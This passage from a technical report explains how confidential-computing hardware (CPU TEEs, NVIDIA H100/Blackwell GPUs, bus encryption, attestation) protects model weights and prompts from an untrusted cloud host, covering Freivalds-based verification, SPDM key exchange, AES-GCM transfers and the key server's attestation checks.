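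Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that a bridge from a CPU's TEE to an ordinary accelerator is "not airtight", and that a secure version still needs memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and disabled debugging. For the example job, a loader is a reasonable choice if the developer trusts the provider's data center and hypervisor. If the provider is the adversary, a bus tap can collect the weights without invalidating the loader's attestation.

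### Checking an accelerator that nobody trusts

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a neural network's running time, and checking a product takes far less work than computing it. Slalom, a 2019 system, therefore has an ordinary GPU do the multiplications while a CPU's TEE checks them and performs the lighter nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

The check is Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the TEE gives the GPU two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and gets back a matrix C that should equal AB. The TEE picks a random vector r, which it keeps from the GPU, and tests whether

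A(Br) = Cr.

If C is correct, A(Br) always equals Cr. The TEE computes Br, multiplies A by the result, and separately computes Cr. Each of these three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications, so the check takes 3n², while computing AB in the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, or about 1,400 times fewer. If B holds fixed weights, the TEE can compute Br once and store it secretly, which removes a third of the multiplications from each later check.

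To see how often a wrong answer slips through, let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr = 0, and for row i this means

D_i1 r_1 + D_i2 r_2 + … + D_in r_n = 0.

If every entry of r except r_j is fixed, exactly one value of r_j makes the sum zero, because D_ij is not zero. If the TEE draws r_j at random from 2^20 possible values, the wrong product passes with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. A second test with a fresh r reduces this to about one in a trillion. The bound holds however the GPU produced C, so it covers a faulty chip as well as a malicious host.

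However, the calculation has to be exact. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds its results, so an honest GPU and the TEE would often disagree in the last digits, and allowing a small tolerance would let a dishonest GPU introduce small errors. Slalom therefore works in a prime field, using whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime. According to *SpliTEE* (2026), which adapts Slalom's method to a language model, Slalom rounds inputs and weights to 8 bits and uses the prime 10,485,767.

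This prime is large enough for the 2^20 random values, but it limits the sums that the GPU can return correctly. In the worst case, 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers add up to about 67 million, more than six times the prime, so the remainder would no longer determine the true sum. A designer has to show that real sums stay much smaller than this or choose a larger prime. The TEE also verifies a rounded model, which may not give the same answers as the 16-bit original. Solberg's cryptographic proofs have the same limitation.

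Freivalds' test doesn't hide any data from the GPU, so Slalom masks the inputs separately. Suppose the GPU holds a weight matrix W and the TEE wants xW for a secret input x. The TEE sends x + m, where m is a random vector. The GPU returns (x + m)W, which equals xW + mW, and the TEE subtracts mW to get xW. If m is uniformly random in the prime field and the TEE uses it only once, the mask is in effect a one-time pad, and the host learns nothing about x from x + m.

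Computing mW takes as much work as computing xW, so masking helps the TEE only if it has prepared a stock of masks and their products in advance. If it runs out and uses a mask twice, the host can subtract one masked input from the other and obtain the exact difference between the two secret inputs. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in systems that rely on noise prepared this way.

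Slalom's mask also leaves the weights exposed, since the GPU needs W to do the multiplication. Soter, another system that the same paper describes, multiplies the weights by a secret number before sending them to the GPU. This hides their scale but not the ratios between them. The paper also describes a way to check the GPU without Freivalds' test. The TEE stores the correct outputs for a few known inputs, combines those inputs using secret coefficients, and mixes the result into a batch of real work. Because the operation is linear, combining the stored outputs with the same coefficients gives the correct answer, which the TEE can compare with the GPU's.

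Large language models strain this approach more than the image networks Slalom was built for. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a cycle in which the GPU computes and sends data to the TEE, the TEE checks the data or applies a nonlinear step, and the GPU starts again. This cycle repeats many times for each output token.

The problem is worst in attention, where the model scores how relevant each token is to every other. A 4,096-token prompt produces up to 16.8 million scores for each attention head (a parallel copy of the step) in every layer. The function that turns these scores into proportions is nonlinear, so under Slalom's division of labour the scores have to be sent to the TEE. The paper proposes a system called Veriation to reduce this traffic.

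The simple mask also does not work for attention. In xW, the weights are fixed, so the TEE can compute mW ahead of time. In attention, the model multiplies two matrices that both depend on the prompt. If the TEE masks both, the GPU's answer contains products of each secret matrix with the other's mask. The TEE cannot compute these before the prompt arrives, and computing them afterwards takes about as much work as the original multiplication. *SpliTEE* replaces Slalom's mask with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to hide individual inputs, and reports shorter running times. But it omits Freivalds' test because its threat model assumes that the GPU follows instructions, an assumption that an auditor who expects the host to cheat could not make.

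In the example job, checking the accelerator leaves the 140 GB of weights in plaintext on the host, so it does not suit a developer who needs to keep them secret. It would suit a publicly released model that handles private prompts. It would also help an auditor when the host is the firm that owns the weights, since that host already has them. The auditor could be confident that the GPU did the matrix multiplications correctly without relying on the GPU's maker, but would still have to rely on the CPU's TEE, and the firm has physical access to that CPU.

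### Which accelerators protect themselves in late 2026

NVIDIA's GPUs, from the H100 generation onwards, are the main choice for a developer who wants to rent an accelerator with native protection. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source inference service built on Intel TDX and an H100, which shows that a group can combine the two without special access to the chip makers.

| Accelerator | What protects data on it | Who vouches for the hardware |
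|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell GPUs | Native protection, paired with a confidential VM | NVIDIA for the GPU; Intel or AMD for the CPU |
| Google TPU, in Google's Private AI Compute | Google's own design, alongside AMD SEV-SNP | Google for the TPU |
| Apple's servers for Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own hardware and software | Apple |
| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | The Nitro hypervisor and AWS's limits on its staff | AWS |
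| Graphcore IPU with trusted extensions | Native protection, in an experimental prototype | Graphcore |

Google and Apple use their protected hardware to run their own services, but that does not show what an outside developer can rent. *OpenPcc* describes Google's TPU attestation as proprietary and Apple's system as practically impossible for others to adopt. It also argues that a service's operator should not vouch for the service's hardware, since a compromised insider could then corrupt both the service and the attestation. By that standard, a developer renting an NVIDIA GPU from a cloud provider is better placed than a user of Apple's service.

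For a developer who distrusts AWS itself, the company's limits on its own staff cannot replace native protection on Trainium and Inferentia.

AMD's SEV-SNP does not by itself extend to an AMD GPU attached to the confidential VM. For any accelerator, the developer should check the manufacturer's documentation for the exact model and firmware version on offer to confirm that the chip decrypts data internally, blocks the host from its memory and debugging features, and signs attestation reports with a key the manufacturer has certified. If any of these features is undocumented, the developer should plan as if the accelerator were unprotected.

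## Moving data across the untrusted bus

In NVIDIA's paired design, weights and prompts cross a PCIe bus that the host controls. Before this transfer, the GPU must start from unaltered firmware, agree on keys with the VM, and block the host from accessing its registers and memory. The H100 is the best-documented GPU that does this, largely because researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have worked out much of what NVIDIA leaves unpublished. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Gu, Stephen and colleagues modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver to record its exchanges with an H100.

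### Starting from signed firmware

Besides the cores that run the model, an H100 contains several small processors for management and security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and exchanges commands with the driver. SEC2, a second security processor, verifies signed commands and wipes memory. Copy engines move data into and out of the GPU by DMA.

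Gu and colleagues describe this start-up sequence:

1. Code fixed in the FSP's silicon checks NVIDIA's signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards carry a separate security chip that makes the same check.
2. The driver in the VM places the GSP's firmware in unprotected main memory. It sends the FSP the address, along with the firmware's hashes, public keys and signatures.
3. The FSP copies the first part of that firmware into the GPU and runs it only if the signature is valid.
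4. This first part loads the rest of the GSP's firmware into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

The host can write to the memory that holds the firmware in step 2, but this does not help an attacker because the FSP checks its own copy. If the FSP checked the original and copied it afterwards, the host could swap the firmware in between. When the host tampers with the firmware, the check fails, the GSP does not start, and the VM cannot use the GPU.

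A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but an old release with a known flaw also has a valid signature. The developer can detect such a release only by reading the firmware version in the GPU's attestation report.

According to an NVIDIA forum post, the GSP starts SEC2, but this step happens inside the chip, where outsiders cannot observe it. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs.

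### One handshake and 44 keys

The VM's driver and the GSP need a shared secret that the host does not know, even though every message between them crosses the host's bus. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the session includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

In the textbook form of this exchange, both sides know a large prime p and a number g, neither of them secret. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at

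g^(ab) mod p.

The host sees both messages but has no practical way to work out a, b or the result. However, it could run one exchange with the VM and another with the GPU, then read everything it relays between them. The driver prevents this by checking that the device at the other end holds a key certified by NVIDIA.

Both sides derive 44 session keys from the shared secret, as Gu and colleagues found for the H100:

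| GPU unit | Keys | What the keys protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Driver commands and replies (2), small memory transfers in each direction (2), two kinds of memory-fault report (2) |
| SEC2 | 6 | An encryption key and a signing key for each of three users: applications, the kernel driver and memory wiping |
| Copy engines | 32 | Eight engines, each with separate keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for applications and the kernel driver |

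Each direction has its own key, so the host cannot take a block that the GPU encrypted and send it back to the GPU as if it came from the VM. Applications never receive the kernel driver's keys, which limits the damage a compromised application can do. But all channels on one copy engine share that engine's keys, so two applications in the same VM may hold the same key. A developer who needs to protect customers from each other's programs should give them separate VMs.

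The GPU starts a new session only after a reset that wipes its memory and discards the old keys. If the host reassigns the GPU from one VM to another, the second VM receives a GPU with none of the first VM's data or keys.

### Closing the host's view

A PCIe device appears to the CPU as several ranges of memory addresses, called base address registers (BARs). On an H100, BAR0 maps to the registers that control the GPU, and another range maps to GPU memory. When a hypervisor assigns the GPU to a VM, the host keeps access to both unless the GPU blocks it.

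In confidential mode, a firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from protected GPU memory, which may take up about 90% of the total. A feature called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers. Once a GPU core has touched protected memory, any attempt it makes to reach addresses outside that memory causes a memory fault. Applications have to send their results out through a copy engine, which encrypts them.

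Gu and colleagues measured how much the decoupler hides by reading all 16 MB of BAR0 in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads per pass, once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The decoupler cuts the number of readable fields by a factor of about 320. It returns zero whether a field is hidden or unused, so an attacker cannot tell which addresses are worth investigating. The host needs some access to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what all 1,042 fields that remain readable contain. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what these fields do and why the host needs them. The scan only read the fields, so it does not show which ones the host could also change.

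Administrators can also control a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that works even when the server's operating system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block this controller from reaching tenant data and let it read only basic information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection.

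The host can change the GPU's confidential-computing setting, but the change takes effect only after a reset, which wipes the GPU. The host therefore cannot open the firewall while the weights are inside. It could start the GPU with protection off, but the attestation report would show this.

### One block of prompts, there and back

Suppose the inference program has 1 MiB of tokenized customer prompts to send. The VM encrypts them with AES-GCM, which hides data and detects changes to it. AES-GCM divides the data into 16-byte blocks, so 1 MiB becomes 65,536 blocks. Each message also needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key.

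Write P_i for the i-th plaintext block, K for the key, ‖ for joining strings and ⊕ for comparing two strings bit by bit, with a 1 wherever they differ. The i-th ciphertext block is

C_i = P_i ⊕ AES_K(IV ‖ i + 1).

AES turns the key, the IV and a block number into 16 bytes that look random, and ⊕ uses them to scramble the plaintext. Applying the same bytes again restores it. AES-GCM also computes a 16-byte tag from the key, the IV and all the ciphertext. The message then travels as follows:

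1. The CUDA driver, the part of NVIDIA's software that runs inside the application, takes the copy engine's key for incoming data and the next IV. The CPU encrypts the prompts in private memory and computes the tag.
2. The CPU copies the ciphertext and tag to the staging buffer. The host can read them, and can see how much data is there.
3. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe.
4. The copy engine computes the tag again with its own copy of the key and its own IV counter. If the two tags match, it decrypts the prompts into protected GPU memory.
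5. The GPU's cores run the model on the plaintext.
6. The copy engine encrypts the answers with its key for outgoing data and places them in the staging buffer. The driver copies them into private memory, then checks and decrypts them.

Both sides increase their IV counters after every message. At 1 MiB per message, loading the example job's 140 GB of weights takes about 133,500 messages.

Without the authentication tag, an attacker with a device on the bus could flip one bit of the ciphertext, and the same bit would flip in the plaintext. Token number 1,000 could become token number 1,001, and the model would answer a different prompt without any warning. With the tag, the copy engine detects a mismatch and the transfer fails, so the attacker can stop the job but can't change its inputs undetected without forging a valid tag. For a message of this length, the chance of doing that in a single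 attempt is at most about 1 in 5 × 10³³.

The host could attempt a replay by recording message 7 and sending it again in place of message 8. The copy engine uses its own counter rather than an IV supplied with the message, so it checks message 7's tag against the IV for message 8, and the check fails. The same check catches a message that the host drops or delivers out of order.

**A reused counter value.** If the VM encrypts two messages, P and P′, with the same key and IV, the random-looking bytes cancel out:

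C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′.

If two messages are encrypted with the same key and IV, an attacker who knows one of them, perhaps because it is a published system prompt, can recover the other. Reuse also weakens the protection of the secret value used to compute the authentication tags. If both sides repeat the same IV, the tags still match and the transfer succeeds without an error. The software therefore has to prevent reuse in advance by changing the key or stopping transfers.

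NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that transfers fail when a copy engine runs out of IVs. A counter that used all 96 bits of the IV would outlast any server, but part of each IV probably identifies the channel, which leaves fewer bits for counting messages. Failing is safer than continuing, which would repeat an IV.

A key can also encrypt too much data even if no IV repeats. After q blocks, an attacker's chance of telling AES-GCM ciphertext from random noise is roughly q²/2^129. Loading 140 GB takes about 2^33 blocks, so the chance is around 1 in 2^63. If one key encrypted 4 GB every second for a year, the chance would rise to about one in ten million. Telling ciphertext from noise is far from reading it, but NVIDIA advises customers to decide how much risk they accept and change keys accordingly.

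As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key changes during a session on Blackwell GPUs or in the H100's eight-GPU mode. In the eight-GPU mode, the example job's developer has to shut down and restart the VM to get new keys.

### Six kinds of traffic

Besides prompts and weights, the bus carries commands from the driver, fault reports from the GPU, and signals that tell each side when the other has finished a task. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths between the VM and the GPU and examined what the host could see or alter on each.

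| Data path | What the VM and GPU protect | What the host can still see or alter | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Contents of commands and replies, encrypted | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes | Encrypt this metadata too |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Data, encrypted | How long each transfer takes, which hints at its size | Make transfer times constant or add random delays |
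| GPU memory-fault reports | Report contents, encrypted | A pointer that moves when a new fault occurs | None; the team considers the risk low |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Later commands and completion signals, encrypted; set-up commands, signed | Queue pointers and completion signals of the set-up channel | Encrypt these fields |
| Memory wiping | Commands, signed but not encrypted | The commands themselves and the signals that report completion | Protect the channel more strongly |
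| CUDA, which carries weights, prompts and model code | Probably all sensitive data, encrypted | Unknown | None until outsiders can inspect the code |

The host cannot write its own driver commands because it lacks the key, but it might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder existing commands by changing the queue positions. Gu and colleagues say that this could partly undermine the integrity of a program's execution. They show that the queue positions are exposed but do not demonstrate an attack that changes a model's output. Such an attack would matter more to an auditor than the timing leaks, because the auditor needs to know that the recorded program ran as written.

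The timing leak involves the driver's own small transfers. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 of them during one VM's lifetime. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer. A host that watches the command queue could therefore estimate their sizes, although it already sees how much bulk data passes through the staging buffer.

In confidential mode the GPU decrypts commands before running them, so it needs a way to run the first decryption command. Unified memory does this through a set-up channel to SEC2. The driver signs a fixed set of commands, and SEC2 checks the signatures and runs the commands to create 16 channels inside protected memory. These channels then decrypt and launch all later commands. The fixed commands contain no secrets, so leaving them unencrypted does little harm. The pointers to them are a weakness because the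 host might redirect SEC2 to different commands, although SEC2 should still reject any command without a valid signature.

Memory wiping has a similar weakness. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so its completion signals return unprotected. A host that altered one might cause the driver to treat a wipe as complete before it was. A separate wipe, which accompanies a GPU reset, clears the memory before another tenant can use it.

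The researchers know least about CUDA, the path that carries the weights and prompts. NVIDIA does not publish the source code of its CUDA driver, so Gu and colleagues watched the driver collect its keys and intercepted its calls to the OpenSSL encryption library. The calls fit the route described above, but they do not show whether CUDA encrypts everything it should. The team lists five kinds of data that need protection: the user's data, the model's code, the code's arguments, its launch settings, and the command queues.

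Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper records no reply. They note that newer drivers have two dedicated keys for memory wiping, where older ones reused a general key. The newer drivers sign commands with one key and leave the other unused, though Gu and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the wiping channel.

### Removing the staging buffer

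With a staging buffer, every transfer needs a software encryption step and an extra copy, and programmers have to remember to protect each kind of data that passes through. Newer hardware lets the VM admit the GPU to its private memory instead, using three standards:

- SPDM identifies the device and sets up keys, as it does now.
- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware.
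- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a VM accepts a device, and how that trust ends.

Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO let a GPU read and write a VM's private memory by DMA. A trusted component on the CPU side first checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then passes this evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU. The IOMMU, an address-translation unit in the CPU platform, enforces the limits on the GPU's access. On Intel systems, a bit in each PCIe packet marks traffic from an accepted device.

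The direct path should also close some of the gaps in the table above, since queue pointers and completion signals could stay in private memory. The host could still observe when traffic crosses the bus and roughly how much. Direct access also creates a new risk for the VM, because a faulty or malicious GPU can reach whatever private memory the IOMMU allows, whereas with a staging buffer it can read only what the VM chose to send.

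Both the CPU and GPU must support the direct path, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell as the first GPU capable of it, but the software has lagged behind. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that users can choose TDISP and IDE on Blackwell with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers, but later in the same paper they describe this as a future alternative to the staging buffer.

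According to NVIDIA's release notes, the Hopper GPUs, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition all used staging buffers in August 2025. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still did so with driver version 590. Linux gained its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests on a newer Blackwell server with driver 595 but an older Linux version, 6.17, on the host, so those tests probably relied on staging buffers too. A developer who wants the direct path should get the provider to confirm that it is active on the exact server it is offering.

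### Links between GPUs

The example job needs more than one GPU, but the first software releases for confidential H100s allowed only one per VM. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode for H100 and H200 servers that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single VM. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted but still encrypts data crossing PCIe.

Encrypting NVLink traffic between H100 GPUs would work much like encrypting a copy from the CPU. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into the unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would fetch it and decrypt it into its own protected memory. Each of the 28 pairs of GPUs would need its own keys, and both GPUs would have to do extra work for every exchange. GPUs running one large model exchange data constantly, so NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of Protected PCIe to improve performance.

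Protected PCIe mode still blocks attacks through the host's software. No other tenant shares the switches, and attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs. The remaining risk is physical tapping. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, concedes that tapping could expose the data but adds that NVLink is proprietary, so equipment for decoding its traffic may be hard to obtain. That difficulty may deter a technician acting alone but is less likely to deter a state or an audited firm.

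The developer can keep the weights off NVLink by having the VM send each GPU its own 17.5 GB of weights over PCIe, but intermediate results computed from the prompts still travel between GPUs.

The alternative is to fit the model onto one GPU. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take 70 GB. If 90% of an H100's 80 GB is protected, that leaves only 2 GB of protected memory for the model's working data, which is too little to serve many customers. At 4 bits, the weights take 35 GB and fit easily, but the coarser rounding can change the model's answers, and the developer would have to declare the rounded version to the auditor.

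Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. This feature also reached customers later than the documents suggest. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still limited the B200 to one GPU per VM. A user in the thread later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 servers worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. NVIDIA now says that HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential mode across up to eight GPUs.

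NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a GPU exchange data directly with a network card, as incompatible with confidential mode. When a job spans several servers, data leaving a GPU for another server must therefore return through the staging buffer to the VM, which must encrypt it again before it reaches the network.

### Encryption inside the GPU

Whether a GPU encrypts its memory depends on where the memory chips sit. NVIDIA's engineers confirm that the H100 does not encrypt the memory inside its package, so only the firewall protects that memory. The RTX PRO 6000 uses memory chips outside the processor's package, where a probe could reach the connections more easily. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the GPU encrypts traffic to those chips.

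For the B200, the same release notes describe the staging buffer but do not mention memory encryption, so developers should assume that its package memory holds plaintext, as the H100's does.

| NVIDIA hardware | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, one GPU per VM | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Not used | Plaintext behind the firewall |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Plaintext | Plaintext behind the firewall |
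| HGX B200 | Encrypted, through a staging buffer as of driver 590 | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | No encryption documented |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Not available with one GPU per VM | Encrypted on the way to external memory chips |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Within NVIDIA's claimed security domain | Within NVIDIA's claimed security domain | Described as protected, method not stated |

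The last row rests on NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*, which describes one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA says there that the system protects GPU memory but does not explain how, so the protection could be only a firewall. Until NVIDIA documents the method, developers have no basis for treating Rubin as safer than the H100 against probes inside the package.

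## Checking the attestation before releasing weights or data

Encryption on the bus protects the weights only if the right software and the right chips hold the keys at each end. In the example job, the developer can encrypt the 140 GB of weights and upload them to the provider before checking anything. Nobody can read them without a 32-byte key, which the developer keeps on a key server that the provider does not run. The server releases the key only after it checks signed evidence from the CPU and every GPU.

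### The verifier's procedure

Here the key server is the verifier, and all eight H100s belong to one confidential VM that runs the developer's loader.

1. The key server generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the VM.
2. The loader generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in the VM's encrypted memory. It passes the nonce to each GPU and collects the GPUs' signed reports. It then requests a CPU report and places in it a hash of the nonce, the public key and all the GPU reports.
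3. The key server checks the CPU report's signature against a root certificate from Intel or AMD that it already holds, and compares the VM's measurements with its reference values.
4. For each GPU, it follows a chain of five certificates from the key that signs the GPU's reports up to NVIDIA's root, using its own stored copy of the root.
5. It asks NVIDIA's status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of these certificates. If no answer arrives, the check fails.
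6. It checks the signature on each GPU report and compares the report's 64 measurement records with values that NVIDIA has signed.
7. It recomputes the hash from step 2 and compares it with the one in the CPU report. A match ties all the reports to one VM.
8. Only then does it encrypt the weight key with the VM's public key and send it. The host can intercept the message, but only the VM holds the private key that decrypts it.

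On Intel servers, the VM gets the CPU report in step 3 in two stages. It first gets a local report that is valid only on the same machine. The quoting enclave, a small Intel-signed program outside the VM, then turns this report into a "quote" that a remote party can check. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation of Intel TDX and H100 GPUs on Google Cloud by the security firm CENSUS, describes the quote's important fields.

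| Evidence | What it records | When the key server should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates confidential VMs | The hash is not on the approved list |
| MRTD | The VM's initial firmware | The hash is not on the approved list |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | What the VM loads during and after boot | A value differs from the expected one |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the VM chooses | The bytes do not match the hash from step 2 |
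| Debug attribute | Whether the VM runs in debug mode | Debug mode is on |
| Patch status | Whether the platform has current security fixes | The level is below the developer's minimum |

CENSUS built its own Ubuntu image to see whether a customer could predict these values. The predicted RTMR1 value matched exactly. Google's tool reproduced MRTD, although part of the firmware's source is closed. CENSUS did not try to predict RTMR0, which varies with events during start-up. Some other registers were still at zero, which is normal for an image that starts its kernel directly, but a register at zero gives a verifier no evidence about later software.

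The GPU's certificate chain starts with an attestation certificate, which contains the public key for checking the report. The next is the device identity certificate, which belongs to one particular chip, followed by the provisioner, model and root certificates. Gu and colleagues found that the GPU supplies the first two and the driver in the VM supplies the rest. Because the root certificate is self-signed, a compromised driver could supply a false root with a consistent chain beneath it. Checking the chain against a locally stored root prevents this.

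The GPU signs its reports with a key it derives from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware, so the key changes if the firmware does. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier runs inside the VM, so its revocation queries to NVIDIA have to cross the host's network. The host can block these queries, so a verifier that accepts a GPU when it gets no reply could accept a revoked one.

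Each of the 64 records contains a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also includes the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these versions to fetch the matching reference files from NVIDIA. It checks the files' certificates and signatures, then compares each record with the reference values.

A full match shows that the GPU runs the versions named in its report. A GPU running an old release with known flaws can match every record if NVIDIA still supplies the reference file for that release. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a stricter check. Meta hardcodes the VBIOS and switch firmware versions it uses into the checking code, and the VM shuts down if a GPU has any other version.

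A mismatch can also occur without tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail at measurement record 9. To fix it, the customer has to stop the VM fully and start it again; rebooting from inside the VM does not help. A developer who tells the verifier to skip record 9 avoids this interruption but permanently gives up one of the 64 checks.

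Once the GPU passes the check, software in the VM can switch it to a "ready" state, which it needs to run jobs. CENSUS found that the VM had to do this after every reboot and that the state did not appear in the attestation report. The key server therefore has to rely on the measured software in the VM to enforce it.

### Tying the GPU reports to the CPU report

A genuine CPU report and eight genuine GPU reports are worth little if they come from unrelated machines. The host might show the developer a report from a protected GPU while the VM works with an unprotected one. The hash in step 2 addresses this. One suitable form is

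REPORTDATA = SHA-512(n ‖ pk ‖ H(G_1) ‖ … ‖ H(G_8)),

where n is the nonce, pk is the VM's public key, G_i is the report from the i-th GPU and H is a hash function. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, which fill the field exactly. If the host substitutes its own public key, swaps one GPU's report or replays yesterday's evidence, the key server computes a different hash. The host cannot correct the hash in the CPU report without breaking the CPU's signature.

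Meta's servers use a similar arrangement. The CPU signs a hash of the VM's public key and a hash of an evidence bundle, which contains the nonce from the user's phone.

The formula shows that this VM presented these GPU reports. The developer also needs to know that the VM obtained them from the GPUs it is about to use, and that depends on the driver. CENSUS points out that a GPU report covers the GPU's VBIOS, fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. A malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange or bus encryption while the GPU still signed valid reports.

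Evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side. The VM can check its file system against a measured hash before loading the driver from it. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which refuses GPU drivers that lack the Linux distribution's signature. This blocks drivers written by the host, but a signature alone does not identify the version, so the developer should pin the driver version in the measured image.

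CENSUS originally hoped to use an Intel service that checks the CPU and GPU together. The service did not work with Google Cloud's early-access machines, so the team linked the two checks by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the VM.
2. The server program creates a certificate and returns it with a CPU quote that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
3. The client checks the quote, then opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the other end uses the same certificate.
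4. Over this connection it requests GPU attestation. The server program creates a second nonce and checks that confidential mode is on, developer mode is off and the GPU is ready. It then attests the GPU and returns a signed token.
5. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's attestation service and uploads its job over the same connection.

The link between the CPU and GPU reports is weak because the server program chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client cannot use the nonce to tell whether the GPU evidence is new. The client has to trust the server program, and it has grounds to do so only if the CPU's measurements cover that program. ANSSI found that on many cloud offerings the measurements stop at the kernel. Passing the client's nonce to the GPU and including a hash of the GPU's report in the CPU's report would remove this weakness.

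The evaluation dates from April 2025, and some of the problems CENSUS encountered may have been specific to the preview. For instance, a newer NVIDIA driver than the one in the deployment guide crashed the VM's kernel, and CENSUS could not split a GPU among several tenants. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that H100 GPUs are now generally available in Confidential Space, Google's service for processing several parties' data in attested containers.

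Even when the reports are securely linked, they do not show where the machine is. A VM and GPU on a server in an attacker's laboratory could produce signatures as valid as those from the provider's data center. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how customers can look up the CPU's identity in Google's registry of its own hosts. Without such a lookup, the developer knows what kind of chip signed the report but not who owns it.

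### A pass and a refusal

If the provider starts the example job correctly, the key server receives one CPU report and eight GPU reports, with 40 certificates and 512 measurement records. The eight GPUs may share many of the upper certificates, but each has its own identity and attestation certificates. In Protected PCIe mode, the server also checks evidence from the four switches between the GPUs.

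Every signature is valid, every record matches, and the hash ties the reports to one VM, so the key server sends the encrypted 32-byte key. The loader decrypts the weights inside the VM, and the driver sends 17.5 GB of them to each GPU over the encrypted bus. The developer can refuse later requests for the key but cannot take it back from a VM that already has it.

On another day, the provider replaces a failed GPU with a spare that has old firmware. The spare's certificates are genuine and unrevoked, its signature is valid, and all 64 records match NVIDIA's reference values for that old release. It fails only the developer's minimum-version rule. The key server withholds the key from the whole VM, because otherwise the loader would put 17.5 GB of weights on the outdated GPU, along with numbers computed from customers' prompts.

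The key server logs which GPU failed and why. The VM is running but has no model to serve. After the provider updates the firmware and resets the GPU, the procedure restarts with a new nonce. The developer can't tell from the refusal whether the provider was careless or trying to exploit the old firmware, but doesn't need to know to keep the weights safe.

Other faults trip different checks:

| What the host does | Where it shows |
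|---|---|
| Boots an altered kernel | Boot registers in the CPU report |
| Replays an earlier set of reports | Hash in REPORTDATA, because the nonce is different |
| Puts its own public key in place of the VM's | Hash in REPORTDATA |
| Starts a GPU with confidential mode off | GPU report |
| Uses a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has withdrawn | Revocation query |
| Starts an ordinary VM | No valid CPU report arrives |

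### From a hash to a claim about behaviour

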